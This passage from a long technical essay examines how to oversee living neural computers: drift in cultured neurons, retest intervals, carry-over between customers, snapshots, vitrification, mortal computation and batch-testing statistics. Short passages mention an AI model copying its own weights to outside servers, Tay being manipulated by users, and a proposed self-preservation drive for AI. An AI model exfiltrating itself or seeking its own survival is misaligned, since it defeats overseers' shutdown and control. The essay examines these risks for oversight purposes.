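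The design was simple and unusually careful. The team measured each culture for a control hour, then for a baseline hour, then stimulated it and measured it for another hour. If N is the measurement, such as the number of bursts, they compared

|N_after − N_baseline| with |N_baseline − N_control|

The left side contains any effect of the stimulation, plus drift. The right side contains only drift.

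In the first set of experiments, strong pulses through several electrodes changed the bursting more than drift did in only one of 28 cases. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two such cases, and Wagenaar and colleagues suspected that the one case was a fluke.

The change after stimulation looked more promising in the second set, but the same pattern appeared between the baseline hour and the control hour, when nobody had tried to change anything. The responses to some electrodes had risen or fallen across the whole array, much as an earlier laboratory had reported after stimulation. The team traced the pattern to bursts. A test pulse usually produced 10 to 100 spikes, but it could produce more than 500 if it set off a burst. If four of 20 pulses set off bursts in one hour and five did in the next, the average response jumped at every recording electrode.

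In the one procedure that worked, the team sent repeated pairs of pulses to two electrodes, one slightly before the other. Afterwards, responses to the leading electrode were stronger and responses to the following one were weaker, as the timing rule for synapses predicts. The team at first credited background electrical stimulation, which it said had kept the cultures from bursting. The next year, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007), in *Correction*, reported that they had mixed up the codes of two datasets. The successful cultures had received extra magnesium to reduce bursting, and the electrical method had failed. The team withdrew its argument for electrical control. The positive result stands, but its statistics look stronger than they are because the team treated 167 electrode pairs as independent when all of them came from eight experiments on four cultures.

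The failed procedures are more instructive for an evaluator. In most of them, the difference between the baseline and the hour after stimulation was larger than the scatter between trials, so an ordinary before-and-after test would have found an effect. Only the control hour showed that the cultures changed just as much without stimulation. An evaluator who tests a living neural computer in March and again in April will make the same mistake if they base their error bars on the scatter within each session.

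Later groups had more success. Le Feber and colleagues got their cultures to learn in about half of their attempts. They measured change with a *plasticity index*, which is the share of connections that changed significantly multiplied by the average size of the change. The index would be 1 if every connection changed by 100%.

| Treatment | Index after about 1 hour | Index after about 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
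| No stimulation | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Slow pulses, random electrodes | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Slow pulses, one electrode | 0.10 | not tested |
| Training | not tested | 0.43 |

The evidence on untargeted pulses is weaker than the evidence on training because each group had only four to seven experiments, and two of the three comparisons with unstimulated cultures were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

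Shao and colleagues list other positive results, including one from a group that combined rapid bursts of pulses with slow single ones. Le Feber and colleagues point out that this group first discarded the 13% of experiments in which the culture's responses were unstable. That is a sensible way to find plasticity, but it makes cultures look steadier than they are. *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity*, a review of 20 years of such work, still calls it controversial whether cultures can learn, partly because their behaviour keeps changing. There is now fairly good evidence that stimulation changes cultures, but it is much harder to produce a chosen change and tell it apart from drift.

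### Drift in living brains

Neurons in healthy animals also gradually change how they respond to the same thing, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. The changes in cultured neurons may therefore not be due just to their lack of a body and a normal upbringing. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues on mice that had already learned a maze almost perfectly. Neurons in one part of the cortex slowly changed which locations they responded to most, so a decoder trained on one day's recordings was less accurate the more days separated those recordings from the test.

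In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that respond best to lines at a particular angle. The neurons' preferred angles moved by a median of about 0.3 degrees a day, or about 6 degrees over 20 days. The team then fitted mice with goggles that let them see lines at only one angle. After four weeks, the neurons had drifted about as far as usual, but mostly towards the angle the mice could see. Three weeks of normal vision largely reversed the shift across the population.

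To explain this, Bauer and colleagues modelled the change in a synapse's strength w as

Δw = ρ(w)(kH + ξ)

H is the change due to experience, k sets how much experience counts, and ξ is random change that happens regardless of experience. The factor ρ(w) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones. With ξ alone, the neurons' preferences would follow a *random walk*, in which each step is independent of the last, but H influences its direction.

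Cultures may not behave similarly, but if they do, ordinary use could change them in unwelcome ways. For example, a robot's controller that encountered almost nothing but clear paths would tend to gradually adapt to them and become worse at responding to people.

Animals evidently cope with drift, and *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) suggests one way. People's brain responses to images changed over many months, but the differences between the responses to different images did not, so other brain areas could still tell the images apart. A living neural computer with a frozen decoder has no other brain areas that could adjust, so its engineers would have to build something that adjusts to the drift.

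### How long a test result stays good

Suppose a tissue-based controller is meant to stop a machine whenever a person comes near. It does so in 95% of simulated cases, and the operator won't accept less than 90%. The margin m is then 5 percentage points.

Assume that the controller's true score follows a random walk. Each day it moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation s of 1 point. After t days, the total change has a standard deviation of s√t. The score might fall below 90% and recover before the next test, so the operator should count every crossing of the limit. For a random walk with small steps, the chance of at least one crossing within t days is twice the chance of being below the limit on day t:

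P = 2Φ(−m / (s√t))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the operator accepts a 5% risk, m/(s√t) must be at least 1.96, which gives

t = (m / 1.96s)² = (5 / 1.96)² ≈ 6.5 days

The controller needs a new test within a week. Other margins and rates of drift give very different answers:

| Margin | s = 0.5 points | s = 1 point | s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
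| 2 points | 4 days | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 5 points | 26 days | 6.5 days | 1.6 days |
| 10 points | 104 days | 26 days | 6.5 days |

Because of the square in the formula, doubling the drift cuts the interval to a quarter.

These intervals assume that the test has no sampling error. A score of 95% from 400 trials has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The resulting variance, 1.2, equals that of 1.2 days of drift, so a cautious operator would shorten the interval by 1.2 days and retest after 5.3 days. With only 100 trials, the interval shrinks to 1.8 days.

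For an artificial network, the remedy would be a longer test. But suppose that every trial also nudges the tissue, adding a random change with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Then 400 trials add as much variance as four days of drift, and the result is good for only 1.3 days. A test of 100 trials is worse still, at 0.8 days, because it measures the score so poorly. The best length is about 220 trials, which gives 2.1 days. (This counts all the disturbance as if it came after the measurement, so it is slightly pessimistic.)

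All of these numbers are invented, and most of the assumptions would fail for real tissue. If experience pushed the drift in one direction, the score could fall steadily instead of wandering, and a fall of 1 point a day would use up the margin in five days. A change of fluid could use up the margin in an hour. Homeostasis might pull the score back and make longer intervals safe. The operator would also have to estimate s, and ten daily changes in the score, even if measured perfectly, would determine s² only to within about 45%.

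The 5% risk applies to each interval, and a culture that lived for six months would go through 28 of them. Even if the operator brought the score back to 95% at each test, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 76%. An operator who wanted a 5% risk over the culture's whole life would have to test much more often, and each extra test would disturb the tissue.

### Tests, customers and attackers

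Le Feber and colleagues used slow pulses no more intense than many tests would be, yet an hour of them roughly doubled the plasticity index. Tests, ordinary work and sabotage all reach the tissue through the same electrodes, and any of them can change it.

Zhou and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment. They left two minutes between trials of different settings, the same rest they gave between games within a trial, and say they can't rule out carry-over from one setting to the next. They varied the order of the settings so that carry-over wouldn't consistently favour any of them, but each trial may still have begun with tissue affected by the previous one. Evaluators would likewise need to randomise the order of their tests, and to report what the tissue had been doing beforehand.

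These changes matter more when customers share a platform. Schottlender and colleagues credit the Cortical Cloud and FinalSpark's Neuroplatform with opening the field to scientists who have no laboratory for living cells. An ordinary cloud provider can wipe a machine's memory between customers, but if a biological platform passes a culture from one customer to the next, the second receives whatever changes the first one's stimulation left behind. A drug test might then measure the effects of the previous customer's experiment as well as those of the drug. Zhou and colleagues ran their trials through the Cortical Cloud, so their doubt about a two-minute rest applies directly to such a service. Much of the carry-over may fade, as the cart-pole organoids' skill did within about 45 minutes, but the widespread changes that le Feber and colleagues found were still present when they recorded the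 cultures after training.

An attacker could exploit the same property. Anyone with permission to send pulses could alter the tissue without editing any files, so a software check would find nothing wrong. Work by Wagenaar and colleagues suggests that planting a particular behaviour this way would be difficult, because they had full access to their cultures and still mostly failed to produce changes they could distinguish from drift.

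Damaging a culture would be easier. Neurons that fire too much can take in so much calcium that they die, and excessive electrical charge can injure tissue, which is why designers of brain implants limit it. Inputs that seem safe one at a time can also cause harm when repeated. In the 1960s Graham Goddard found that daily stimulation of a rat's brain, at first too weak to cause a seizure, eventually caused one each time. Security researchers have since simulated attacks on brain implants and found that malicious stimulation could disrupt a network's normal activity. These findings come from animals and simulations, so they don't show how easily someone could sabotage a rented culture, but they suggest that limiting single pulses wouldn't be enough to protect it.

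An investigator might also struggle to prove sabotage. If a controller began to fail, the investigator couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether the cause was an attack, drift, an earlier customer's experiment or a bad batch of fluid. A complete record of the stimulation would be the best evidence, provided the attacker couldn't edit it.

### Artificial systems that keep learning

Some artificial systems also change after release. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Within a day users had got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay's developers faced much the same difficulty as the operator of a neuron culture, because every user's messages trained the system further and people were no longer using the version that had been tested.

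Developers of artificial networks have better options, however. They can turn learning off and leave a network exactly as it was when it passed its tests. They can also let a copy learn in private, test it, and release it only if it passes. And because they wrote the update rule g, they can recover the network's state at any later moment by rerunning the rule from a saved early version, as long as they recorded every input and any random numbers the rule used.

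None of this works for tissue. Drugs can block some kinds of plasticity, but synapses keep changing even in cultures that don't fire, and nobody can restore a culture to an earlier state. Even with a record of every pulse, investigators couldn't work out the tissue's current state, because they don't know g and because some of the changes had no input to record.

### What operators could do about it

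*Continuous monitoring* is the least intrusive remedy. An operator can track firing rates, bursts and task scores without sending any extra pulses, and stop the system when any of these measurements leaves its usual range. This should catch ageing, infection or a failed pump, but it is less likely to catch slow internal change. Minerbi and colleagues found that the overall spread of synapse sizes could stay steady for days while most individual synapses grew or shrank. In the carbachol experiment, normal bursting returned but the synapses did not return to their old sizes. Steady readings are therefore weak evidence that the tissue will respond to a rare situation as it did before.

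*Fixed reference stimuli* test the tissue more directly. The operator sends the same few patterns of pulses at regular intervals and compares the responses. The intervals would have to be long, because an electrode pulsed once a second soon gives a weaker response. The operator would also need a control period like Wagenaar and colleagues', to learn how much the responses vary on their own. Roth and Merriam's result suggests comparing the responses with one another as well as with their earlier values, because a frozen decoder may keep working under some kinds of drift but not others.

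The amount of drift measured also depends on the choice of patterns. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, mice saw the same simple gratings and the same 30-second film about once a week for five to seven weeks, and the amount of drift differed between the two. Responses to simple reference pulses might therefore look stable even when responses to a complicated task have shifted.

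*Recalibration* means retraining the decoder on fresh recordings to keep up with changes in the tissue. It can restore accuracy as long as the tissue's responses still contain the necessary information, but it creates a new system that the old approval doesn't cover. It works best for common situations, because those supply plenty of examples. A decoder retrained on a week of clear paths could score well overall and still misread the tissue's response to a person. If the operator recalibrates automatically every night, a steady score might also hide large changes in the tissue, so the operator should keep the old decoder and record how badly it now performs.

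*Access limits* reduce the changes that people cause. A platform could reserve each culture for one customer, cap the total stimulation as well as the strength of each pulse, and give every new user the culture's full history. The CP²N² control software already does part of this by blocking access to a culture that has drifted too far. Reserved cultures would cost more, since fewer people could share each machine, and they would still drift when nobody was using them.

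These measures would work best alongside approvals that expire. An approval for a tissue-based controller could lapse after a set number of days or a set amount of stimulation, whichever comes first, because the tissue changes with both time and use. It could also lapse immediately after a change of fluid or an unexplained shift in the controller's reference responses. The limits would have to come from measurements of that particular culture, since another might drift at a different rate.

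## Why the state cannot be saved or copied

Operators would have less need of approvals that expire if they could save a culture on the day it passed its tests and return to that version whenever it drifted. People who oversee artificial networks do this all the time, because a snapshot of an artificial network is an ordinary file of weights. They use these files in at least five ways:

- They restore an earlier version when an update has made the network worse.
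- They compare the network before and after training by giving both versions the same questions.
- They rerun incidents. An investigator loads the version that misbehaved, repeats the inputs and random numbers exactly, and then changes one thing at a time to find the cause.
- They give outside testers the same model, so that a result from another laboratory applies to the system in use.
- They test many copies at once, and throw away any copy that a test has spoiled.

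A computer can copy such a file without anyone understanding it, but someone would have to measure a culture before making a file of it.

### What a snapshot would have to contain

A full snapshot would record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. It would also include each cell's properties, such as its position over the electrodes and how much current makes it fire, and its chemical state and activity at the moment of saving.

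Suppose a culture has 800,000 neurons and each makes 1,000 connections. (The second number is an assumption, and real cultures vary.) That gives 800 million connections. Twenty bits are enough to number every neuron, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, so the wiring alone takes

800,000,000 × 20 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

The other entries in this table rest on similar guesses.

| Part of the state | What to store | Size | What a CL1 records of it |
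|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 20 bits for each | 2 GB | Nothing directly |
| Strengths | One byte per connection | 0.8 GB | Nothing directly |
| Recent use of each synapse | One byte per connection | 0.8 GB | Nothing directly |
| Cell properties | 100 numbers per neuron | 0.3 GB | Nothing directly |
| Current activity | Voltage at 100 points in each neuron | 0.3 GB | 64 voltages, from outside the cells |
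| Chemical state | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing inside the cells |

Without the chemistry, the total is a little over 4 gigabytes, which a CL1 saving its raw voltages produces in about 22 minutes. Even if the chemistry needed another hundred bytes for every connection, the extra 80 gigabytes would be less than a third of one day's recording. So storage isn't the obstacle. The machine records plenty of data, but it measures the same 64 voltages repeatedly, one for every 12.5 million connections.

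Restoring a saved state would also require setting 800 million synapses to their saved strengths, and experimenters can't yet set even one synapse in a culture to a strength of their choice. Several methods could still do part of what a snapshot would do.

### Mapping the tissue

An electron microscope can show how neurons are wired and roughly how strong their connections are, but the process destroys the tissue. Researchers can slice the sample or etch its surface away with an ion beam between pictures. *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* describes the ion beam method as slower.

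*On human nanoscale synaptome* describes the imaging of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which took 26,500 sections, more than two petabytes of images, and almost six months of continuous work by five microscopes. Imaging a culture of 800,000 neurons would be a job of similar size, because the cell bodies alone would fill about 0.4 cubic millimetres if each was 10 micrometres across. The images would take up several hundred thousand times as much storage as the 4-gigabyte snapshot that researchers hoped to extract from them.

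Someone also has to check the tracing. The same paper cites an estimate that checking the central part of a fruit fly's brain would have taken trained people more than 230 working years in total, at 1,000 connections per person per day. At that pace, 800 million connections would take about 3,200 working years. Software now does much of the tracing, so these figures show the scale of the task and are not a forecast.

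The biologist Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* comes close to providing both. Its team used calcium imaging to record the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex as they responded to visual stimuli, then mapped the same cubic millimetre with an electron microscope. But the recordings covered only excitatory neurons, the kind that make other neurons more likely to fire.

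Mapping a culture would kill it, so an overseer could map each culture only once. After a serious accident, investigators could preserve the culture at once and look for dead cells, or for missing connections near the electrodes that carried a warning signal, but they couldn't rerun the accident. They also couldn't map the same culture before and after training. They would have to compare a group of trained cultures with a group of untrained ones, which would show what training usually does but not what it did to the culture they were worried about.

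### Freezing the tissue

Cryopreservation, the storage of living tissue at very low temperatures, avoids the need to measure the state because the cells themselves hold it. But ice that forms during cooling damages cells and tears the connections between them. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* (2006) reports "extremely poor results" from cooling slices of adult rat brain slowly, by 1.2°C a minute, with each of the antifreeze mixtures tested.

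*Vitrification* prevents ice by replacing much of the water in tissue with other chemicals and cooling the tissue so fast that the liquid inside turns to glass. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of adult mouse hippocampus 350 micrometres thick. They soaked the slices in increasingly strong solutions of these chemicals, cooled them at about 130°C a second on a copper cylinder standing in liquid nitrogen, and stored them for ten minutes to seven days. Then they warmed the slices almost as fast and washed the chemicals out in stages.

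All movement of molecules had stopped during storage, but afterward the neurons fired again and signals crossed their synapses. Small spontaneous signals arrived at the usual rate. This suggests that a stored network can restart even if no one saved its activity, although it may not resume the same pattern.

The team also tested *long-term potentiation*, a lasting strengthening of synapses after rapid stimulation, which many neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory. About an hour after two one-second bursts of pulses, responses had risen to 138% of their starting level in the vitrified slices and 158% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but it could easily be real, because the groups had only seven and eight slices. At another type of synapse, responses rose more in the vitrified slices, to 148%, compared with 125% in fresh ones.

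All of this potentiation took place after rewarming. It shows that the synapses could still strengthen, but not whether the slices would have kept anything they had learned beforehand. One reason to doubt that they would is that some neurons needed more current to fire than before. German and colleagues found the balance between excitation and inhibition unchanged, which they take as a sign that vitrification is unlikely to distort synaptic strengths badly. But this balance is an average over many synapses, so a culture could lose its training while the average stayed the same.

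Nobody knows how the vitrified slices would have fared over weeks, because slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without vitrification. The same team also tried the method on whole mouse brains, and only one attempt in three gave usable tissue.

Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, worked with tissue more like that in a living neural computer. They vitrified human organoids less than half a millimetre across on the 20th day of growth, rewarmed them a day later and grew them alongside untreated ones. The two groups grew at the same rate and developed similar mixtures of cells. They also fired at similar rates on electrode arrays in weeks 18 to 21.

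This is weak evidence that storage preserves a network's state. The team made those recordings more than 100 days after rewarming, so most of the network they measured must have grown after storage. The procedure preserved a young organoid's ability to develop, much as freezing a seed preserves its ability to become a plant. The cells that Zhou and colleagues froze also had no trained network to lose. German and colleagues add that no one had yet achieved full electrical recovery in neurons that matured in culture before cryopreservation.

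Neither team tested whether learning survives vitrification, which is the most important question for snapshots. To test this, an experimenter would train some organoids, check that they had learned, vitrify half of them, and after rewarming compare both halves with untrained organoids. The learned response would have to be durable. Stokes and colleagues' procedure takes about 17 minutes before cooling and 14 minutes after it, and the cart-pole organoids lost their skill after about 45 minutes without practice. With a few minutes of recovery added, an organoid could forget from lack of practice rather than from the cold.

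Even successful vitrification would not give overseers a copy of a culture. When a developer saves an artificial network, the original keeps running, whereas vitrification stops the only culture there is. If its operator rewarms it and it then goes wrong, there is no earlier version to restore. Vitrification could still pause a culture after an incident until investigators arrived, or while a safety board decided what to do. FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026) proposes a similar use in medicine, where doctors could store tissue removed during epilepsy surgery and test drugs on it years later.

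A trained culture also sits on a chip, and its decoder depends on which neurons lie near which electrodes. Engineers would have to either vitrify the chip with the cells, which makes very fast and even cooling harder, or lift the tissue off and put it back in exactly the same place.

### Growing another one

If a culture dies, its operator can grow a replacement from the same cell line. The new neurons will have the same genes but will form different connections, so whatever the old culture had learned will be lost. The replacement will need about three months before it is ready for a first task.

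Zhou and colleagues' best stimulation settings also worked in new cultures, so the settings can be reused without copying a culture's state. In the first stage of their search, the team gave the same settings to several cultures at the same time and used the combined score, leaving out of the main analysis any setting with results from fewer than four machines. This is a reasonable substitute for testing many copies at once when measuring how well settings work. It is much less useful for predicting how one particular culture will behave, since *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) reports that organoids differ considerably in structure and cell mix even under controlled conditions.

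Regrowth and vitrification work well together. Stokes and colleagues stored young organoids for six months and sent them overnight from Michigan to New York, where a laboratory new to the method rewarmed them and grew them to day 90. The shipped organoids contained fewer dividing cells than organoids that had never been vitrified, but so did vitrified organoids that stayed in Michigan. The other cell types were much the same. Outside testers could get sibling organoids this way and repeat a whole training procedure from the start. The results of much longer storage are less certain. One batch kept for over a year grew into smaller organoids with more dying cells, although the team suspects that ordinary variation between batches caused this.

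### Digital copies and logs

An operator could also train an artificial network to imitate the culture and keep the network as a backup. Engineers who work with other unusual hardware build a similar simulation, called a *digital twin*, and use it to work out settings for the real device. *Beyond Silicon* describes the main weakness as a "reality gap", in which the simulation leaves out some of the device's noise and irregularities, so what works on the twin may fail on the device. An accurate twin usually has to match one specific device, not just the design. A twin of living tissue would also need regular updates, because the culture keeps changing after the recordings end.

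*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the internal responses of a network trained to predict neurons' spikes. They most resembled those of biological neurons in the recurrent stage, which carries information from one moment to the next. The paper proposes changes to make the other stages more like biology.

Overseers could run a million tests on a twin and repeat only the hundred most worrying ones on the culture, which would disturb the tissue far less. They couldn't use the twin to rule out a fault in the culture, because such models are least reliable in rare situations. If a twin ever became accurate enough to replace the tissue in an emergency, the operator would have to explain why it shouldn't replace the tissue altogether. The tissue might use less energy, but the artificial version would be better in almost every other way that matters to an overseer.

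Keeping logs is a more modest goal than saving the culture's state, but it is more useful today. Six months of raw voltages from one CL1 would fill about 50 terabytes, which is affordable for any system that does important work. With a complete log, an investigator can establish what the culture received, what it did, when its responses began to change and whether the decoder read them correctly. But replaying the recorded pulses won't reproduce the incident, because the original culture has since changed and a sibling culture is a different network.

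Builders can also limit how much is lost when a culture dies. In an example from Barros and colleagues, cultured neurons help steer a robot by processing signals about contact and slipping, while an artificial system keeps the map and the record of past movements and enforces collision limits. If the culture died, the operator could restore the map and the limits from a file and would only have to train a new culture to process the contact and slip signals.

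### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term *mortal computation* for systems with this problem in a 2022 paper. The hardware learns by using its own quirks, so the values it learns are useful only on that one device. Such a computation "dies with the hardware" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). An ordinary program is immortal in Hinton's sense because it can run on another machine after the first breaks.

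A very small example shows how this happens. Suppose a device multiplies its input x by a weight w and by a factor k that depends on small accidents of manufacture:

y = wkx

The designer wants y to equal x but doesn't know k. In device A, k is 0.8, and trial and error brings the weight to 1.25, the correct value. If someone copies that weight to device B, where k is 1.3, the output is 62.5% too high. The designer could measure k here and correct for it, but a culture has an unknown and changing version of k at every synapse.

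*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes a trade-off that applies to computing hardware in general, not only to living tissue. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, but the same model can run on any of them. Engineers who gave that up could use cheap, low-power analog hardware, as long as they had a learning method that worked without a good model of the hardware. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) applies Hinton's term "mortal computation" to chips that store weights as electrical conductances. Because the devices vary, a network loses accuracy when engineers copy its weights from one chip to another. Those engineers at least know which weights they meant to write, but nobody has such a list for a culture of living neurons.

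Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea of mortal computation can be read in two ways. It could mean an ordinary computation that outsiders don't fully know, in which case better instruments might one day produce a usable backup file. Or it could mean a computation that goes beyond what a conventional computer does, in which case even a perfect record of the tissue might not run anywhere else. Nothing in the experiments on cultures requires the second, more radical reading, because the lack of measurements is enough to explain why nobody can copy the cultures.

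*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) turned the idea into a broader theory. It defines a mortal computer as one that has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, certain states it must maintain to persist, and a way of regulating those states. Its hardware and software are designed as one, and its inference, learning and physical structure all change to reduce free energy. Friston also developed the free energy principle, on which DishBrain's feedback was based. Ororbia and Friston accept that such a system can't be duplicated or moved, but they expect it to save a lot of energy. They note that in conventional computers, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic.

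They list organoids among existing mortal computers, which is clearly right by Hinton's definition but more doubtful by their own, at least for the cultures in today's machines. Individual cells regulate themselves, but pumps and heaters keep the culture as a whole alive, and nothing the neurons do in *Pong* affects whether they receive nutrients.

Hinton describes a system that can't be copied. Ororbia and Friston describe one whose behaviour arises from an urge to preserve itself, and they recommend this as a path to artificial general intelligence. The difference matters for safety because engineers can build hardware that can't be copied without giving it a drive to survive, and an overseer might welcome such hardware but object to the drive.

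### The security benefits

Because a culture's state cannot be copied, the trained tissue cannot be stolen over a network. An intruder in an AI company's network might copy a model's weights and could then run the model anywhere, without its safeguards. Breaking into the computer attached to a culture would expose the encoder, the decoder and the logs, but to steal the tissue, someone would have to carry off the live culture and keep it warm, fed and sterile.

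Tissue also can't copy itself over a network, because a culture has no file of itself to send. With capable artificial systems, one fear is that a model might send its own weights to a server its developers don't control, and that shutting down the original would then achieve little.

Trained cultures are also slow to multiply. A gigabit connection could carry a 4-gigabyte file in about half a minute, and a thousand computers could start running it soon afterwards. An operator who wanted a thousand trained cultures would have to grow each one for about three months and then train it, which would give regulators time to notice. Cultures also have limited lifespans. Talavera and Ulmann put the lifespan of organoids at between about 100 days and 15 months or more, so a badly trained one would eventually stop being a problem. But they call longer life one of the field's most important goals,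 so this limit may weaken.

These benefits apply only to what the tissue has learned. In the Doom project, most of the skill may have been in the encoder, an ordinary program that anyone can copy. If a hybrid system includes a language model, someone could steal or copy that model like any other. A rival with enough access could also record the system's inputs and outputs and train an artificial network to imitate it, without needing the cells themselves.

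Better cryopreservation would let overseers pause a culture and would do little to weaken this protection against theft, because a vitrified culture is still a single object in a tank of liquid nitrogen. Better scanning and modelling would help both overseers and thieves, because a file that let an operator rebuild a trained culture would let anyone who stole it do the same.

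## Testing systems that differ from one another

Since nobody can copy a trained culture, a test result from one doesn't automatically apply to another. An operator first has to find out how similar the cultures are.

### Why cultures grown the same way differ

Some differences between systems come from the cells. Donors have different genes, and two stem-cell lines from the same donor can also differ because cells pick up mutations as they divide. Zhou and colleagues used two human cell lines and several mixtures of neurons and astrocytes, so their cultures differed before anyone connected them to a game.

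Organoids also differ because of the recipes and materials used to grow them. In *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish unguided recipes, which let stem cells organise themselves into several brain regions, from guided ones, which add chemical signals on a schedule to steer the cells towards one region. Unguided organoids are more varied and harder to predict. Many laboratories embed young organoids in Matrigel, a gel extracted from mouse tumours. Its exact composition is unknown and changes from batch to batch. Huang and colleagues suggest synthetic gels of known composition as a more controllable alternative.

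Even genetically identical cells from the same vial form different networks. The cells settle where they land and their fibres connect to whichever neighbours they meet, so both the connections and the cells' positions over the electrodes vary. Zhou and colleagues first put the input electrodes on one side of the chip and the output regions on the other, but neurons covered the chip unevenly, which made this layout limiting. They then moved the input to the centre, equally far from all three output regions. The equal distances remove a built-in bias, but a region with few neurons still gives the decoder little activity to count.

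Cultures can also differ in age. A company may seed them all on the same day, but if it replaces each one as it dies, it will soon be running cultures of different ages.

### How much they differ

In 2017 Helena Kilpinen and colleagues compared 711 stem-cell lines from 301 healthy people. Differences between the donors explained between 5% and 46% of the variation, depending on the trait, so using cells from a single donor would remove only part of it.

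The laboratory that grows neurons can affect them more than the donor does. In 2018, Viola Volpato and colleagues had five laboratories grow neurons from the same two cell lines by the same protocol, and measured which genes were active. Results were acceptably consistent within each laboratory, but the laboratory was the largest source of variation overall. How the laboratories stored the immature cells also affected the results, which is relevant to companies that freeze cells before seeding them.

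Organoids can be more uniform than these results suggest. In 2019 Silvia Velasco and colleagues at Harvard analysed more than 166,000 cells from 21 organoids and found that 95% of the organoids contained virtually the same range of cell types. They varied about as much as real brains do. But the study compared cell types, and two organoids with the same cell types can have quite different connections.

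Electrical activity varies much more. In the 58 developing rat cultures that Wagenaar, Pine and Potter followed, the gaps between bursts ranged from one second to 300. Age and seeding density explained some of this variation, but burst patterns also differed considerably between batches of cells prepared on different occasions. The researchers advised others to use several batches, not just several cultures from one. An evaluator who tests ten cultures from one vial may mistake the quirks of that vial for a property of the technology.

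It is harder to say how much cultures differ in their ability to learn. In Zhou and colleagues' five short games, the middle half of trials with the best 1% of settings improved by between 1.6 and 5.0 percentage points per game. With the best 10% of settings, about a quarter of trials showed no improvement. Each game had only 30 steps, too few to separate real differences between cultures from luck. If every culture had been identical, chance alone would have spread the middle half of trials over about 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.4 observed with the best 1% of settings.

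### Standard recipes and quality checks

In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced a Standardized Organoid Modeling Center at the Frederick National Laboratory in Maryland, with $87 million in contracts for its first three years. The centre is meant to develop and openly share organoid recipes that other laboratories can reproduce. It began with the liver, lung, heart and intestine rather than neural tissue. In standards published in 2023, the International Society for Stem Cell Research had asked laboratories to confirm the identity of their cell lines and check them for genetic damage.

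Huang and colleagues propose a series of checks for neural organoids. Laboratories would start with size, shape and growth, then examine cell types, cell survival, synapse maturity, electrical activity and chemical signalling. The checks that matter depend on the purpose of the study. An organoid that looks right under a microscope may be good enough for studying early development, but a claim about how an organoid works needs evidence of function.

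A living neural computer would need checks that developmental biologists have little reason to make, such as whether the tissue responds reliably to a few reference pulses and whether it can learn a simple task. Standard recipes for growing the tissue could narrow the range of results, but they couldn't give two cultures the same connections.

### A unit, a batch or a method

A successful test can support a claim about one culture at one time, about a production batch, or about a way of growing and training cultures. Suppose again that a controller has to stop a machine when a person comes near.

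| Subject of the claim | Example | What to test | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at one time | Culture 17 stops for people this week | Culture 17, many times | Drift, use, a change of fluid |
| A production batch | At least 95% of the cultures seeded on 1 May learn to stop for people | A random sample of that batch | Different treatment of the untested cultures |
| A method | Cultures grown and trained this way usually learn to stop for people | Cultures from several batches, cell lines and laboratories | A new supplier, cell line or technician |

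People standing next to the machine need the claim about culture 17, the specific culture inside it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product would care more about the method. Zhou and colleagues' main result, that certain settings tend to produce learning, is about a method, so it doesn't establish whether the culture in a particular customer's machine will learn.

The number of units tested limits what an evaluator can conclude about a batch. If a share q of a large batch is good, the chance that n randomly chosen units all pass is qⁿ. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the batch is good, an evaluator must test 59 units without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If all twenty machines in the Singapore rack passed, and they were a random sample of a much larger batch, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that at least 86% of the batch was good.

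For an artificial network, the claims about the unit and the batch are the same, because every copy has the same weights. Small differences in hardware and software can alter the output, but developers can usually measure and control them. The claim about the method is still separate, because training the network again from a different random starting point produces different weights, and the new network needs its own tests.

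### Ruling out one failure in a thousand

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a culture fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 4,740 in total to support the same claim.

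Zhou and colleagues' game gives an idea of how long this would take. Their twelve best settings all divided each step into four "ticks", at one or two ticks a second, so the culture received its input and responded over two to four seconds. Feedback then lasted twice as long, so each step took 6 to 12 seconds. A game of 30 steps takes three to six minutes, or five to eight with the two-minute rest.

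3,000 × 5 minutes = 250 hours

3,000 × 8 minutes = 400 hours

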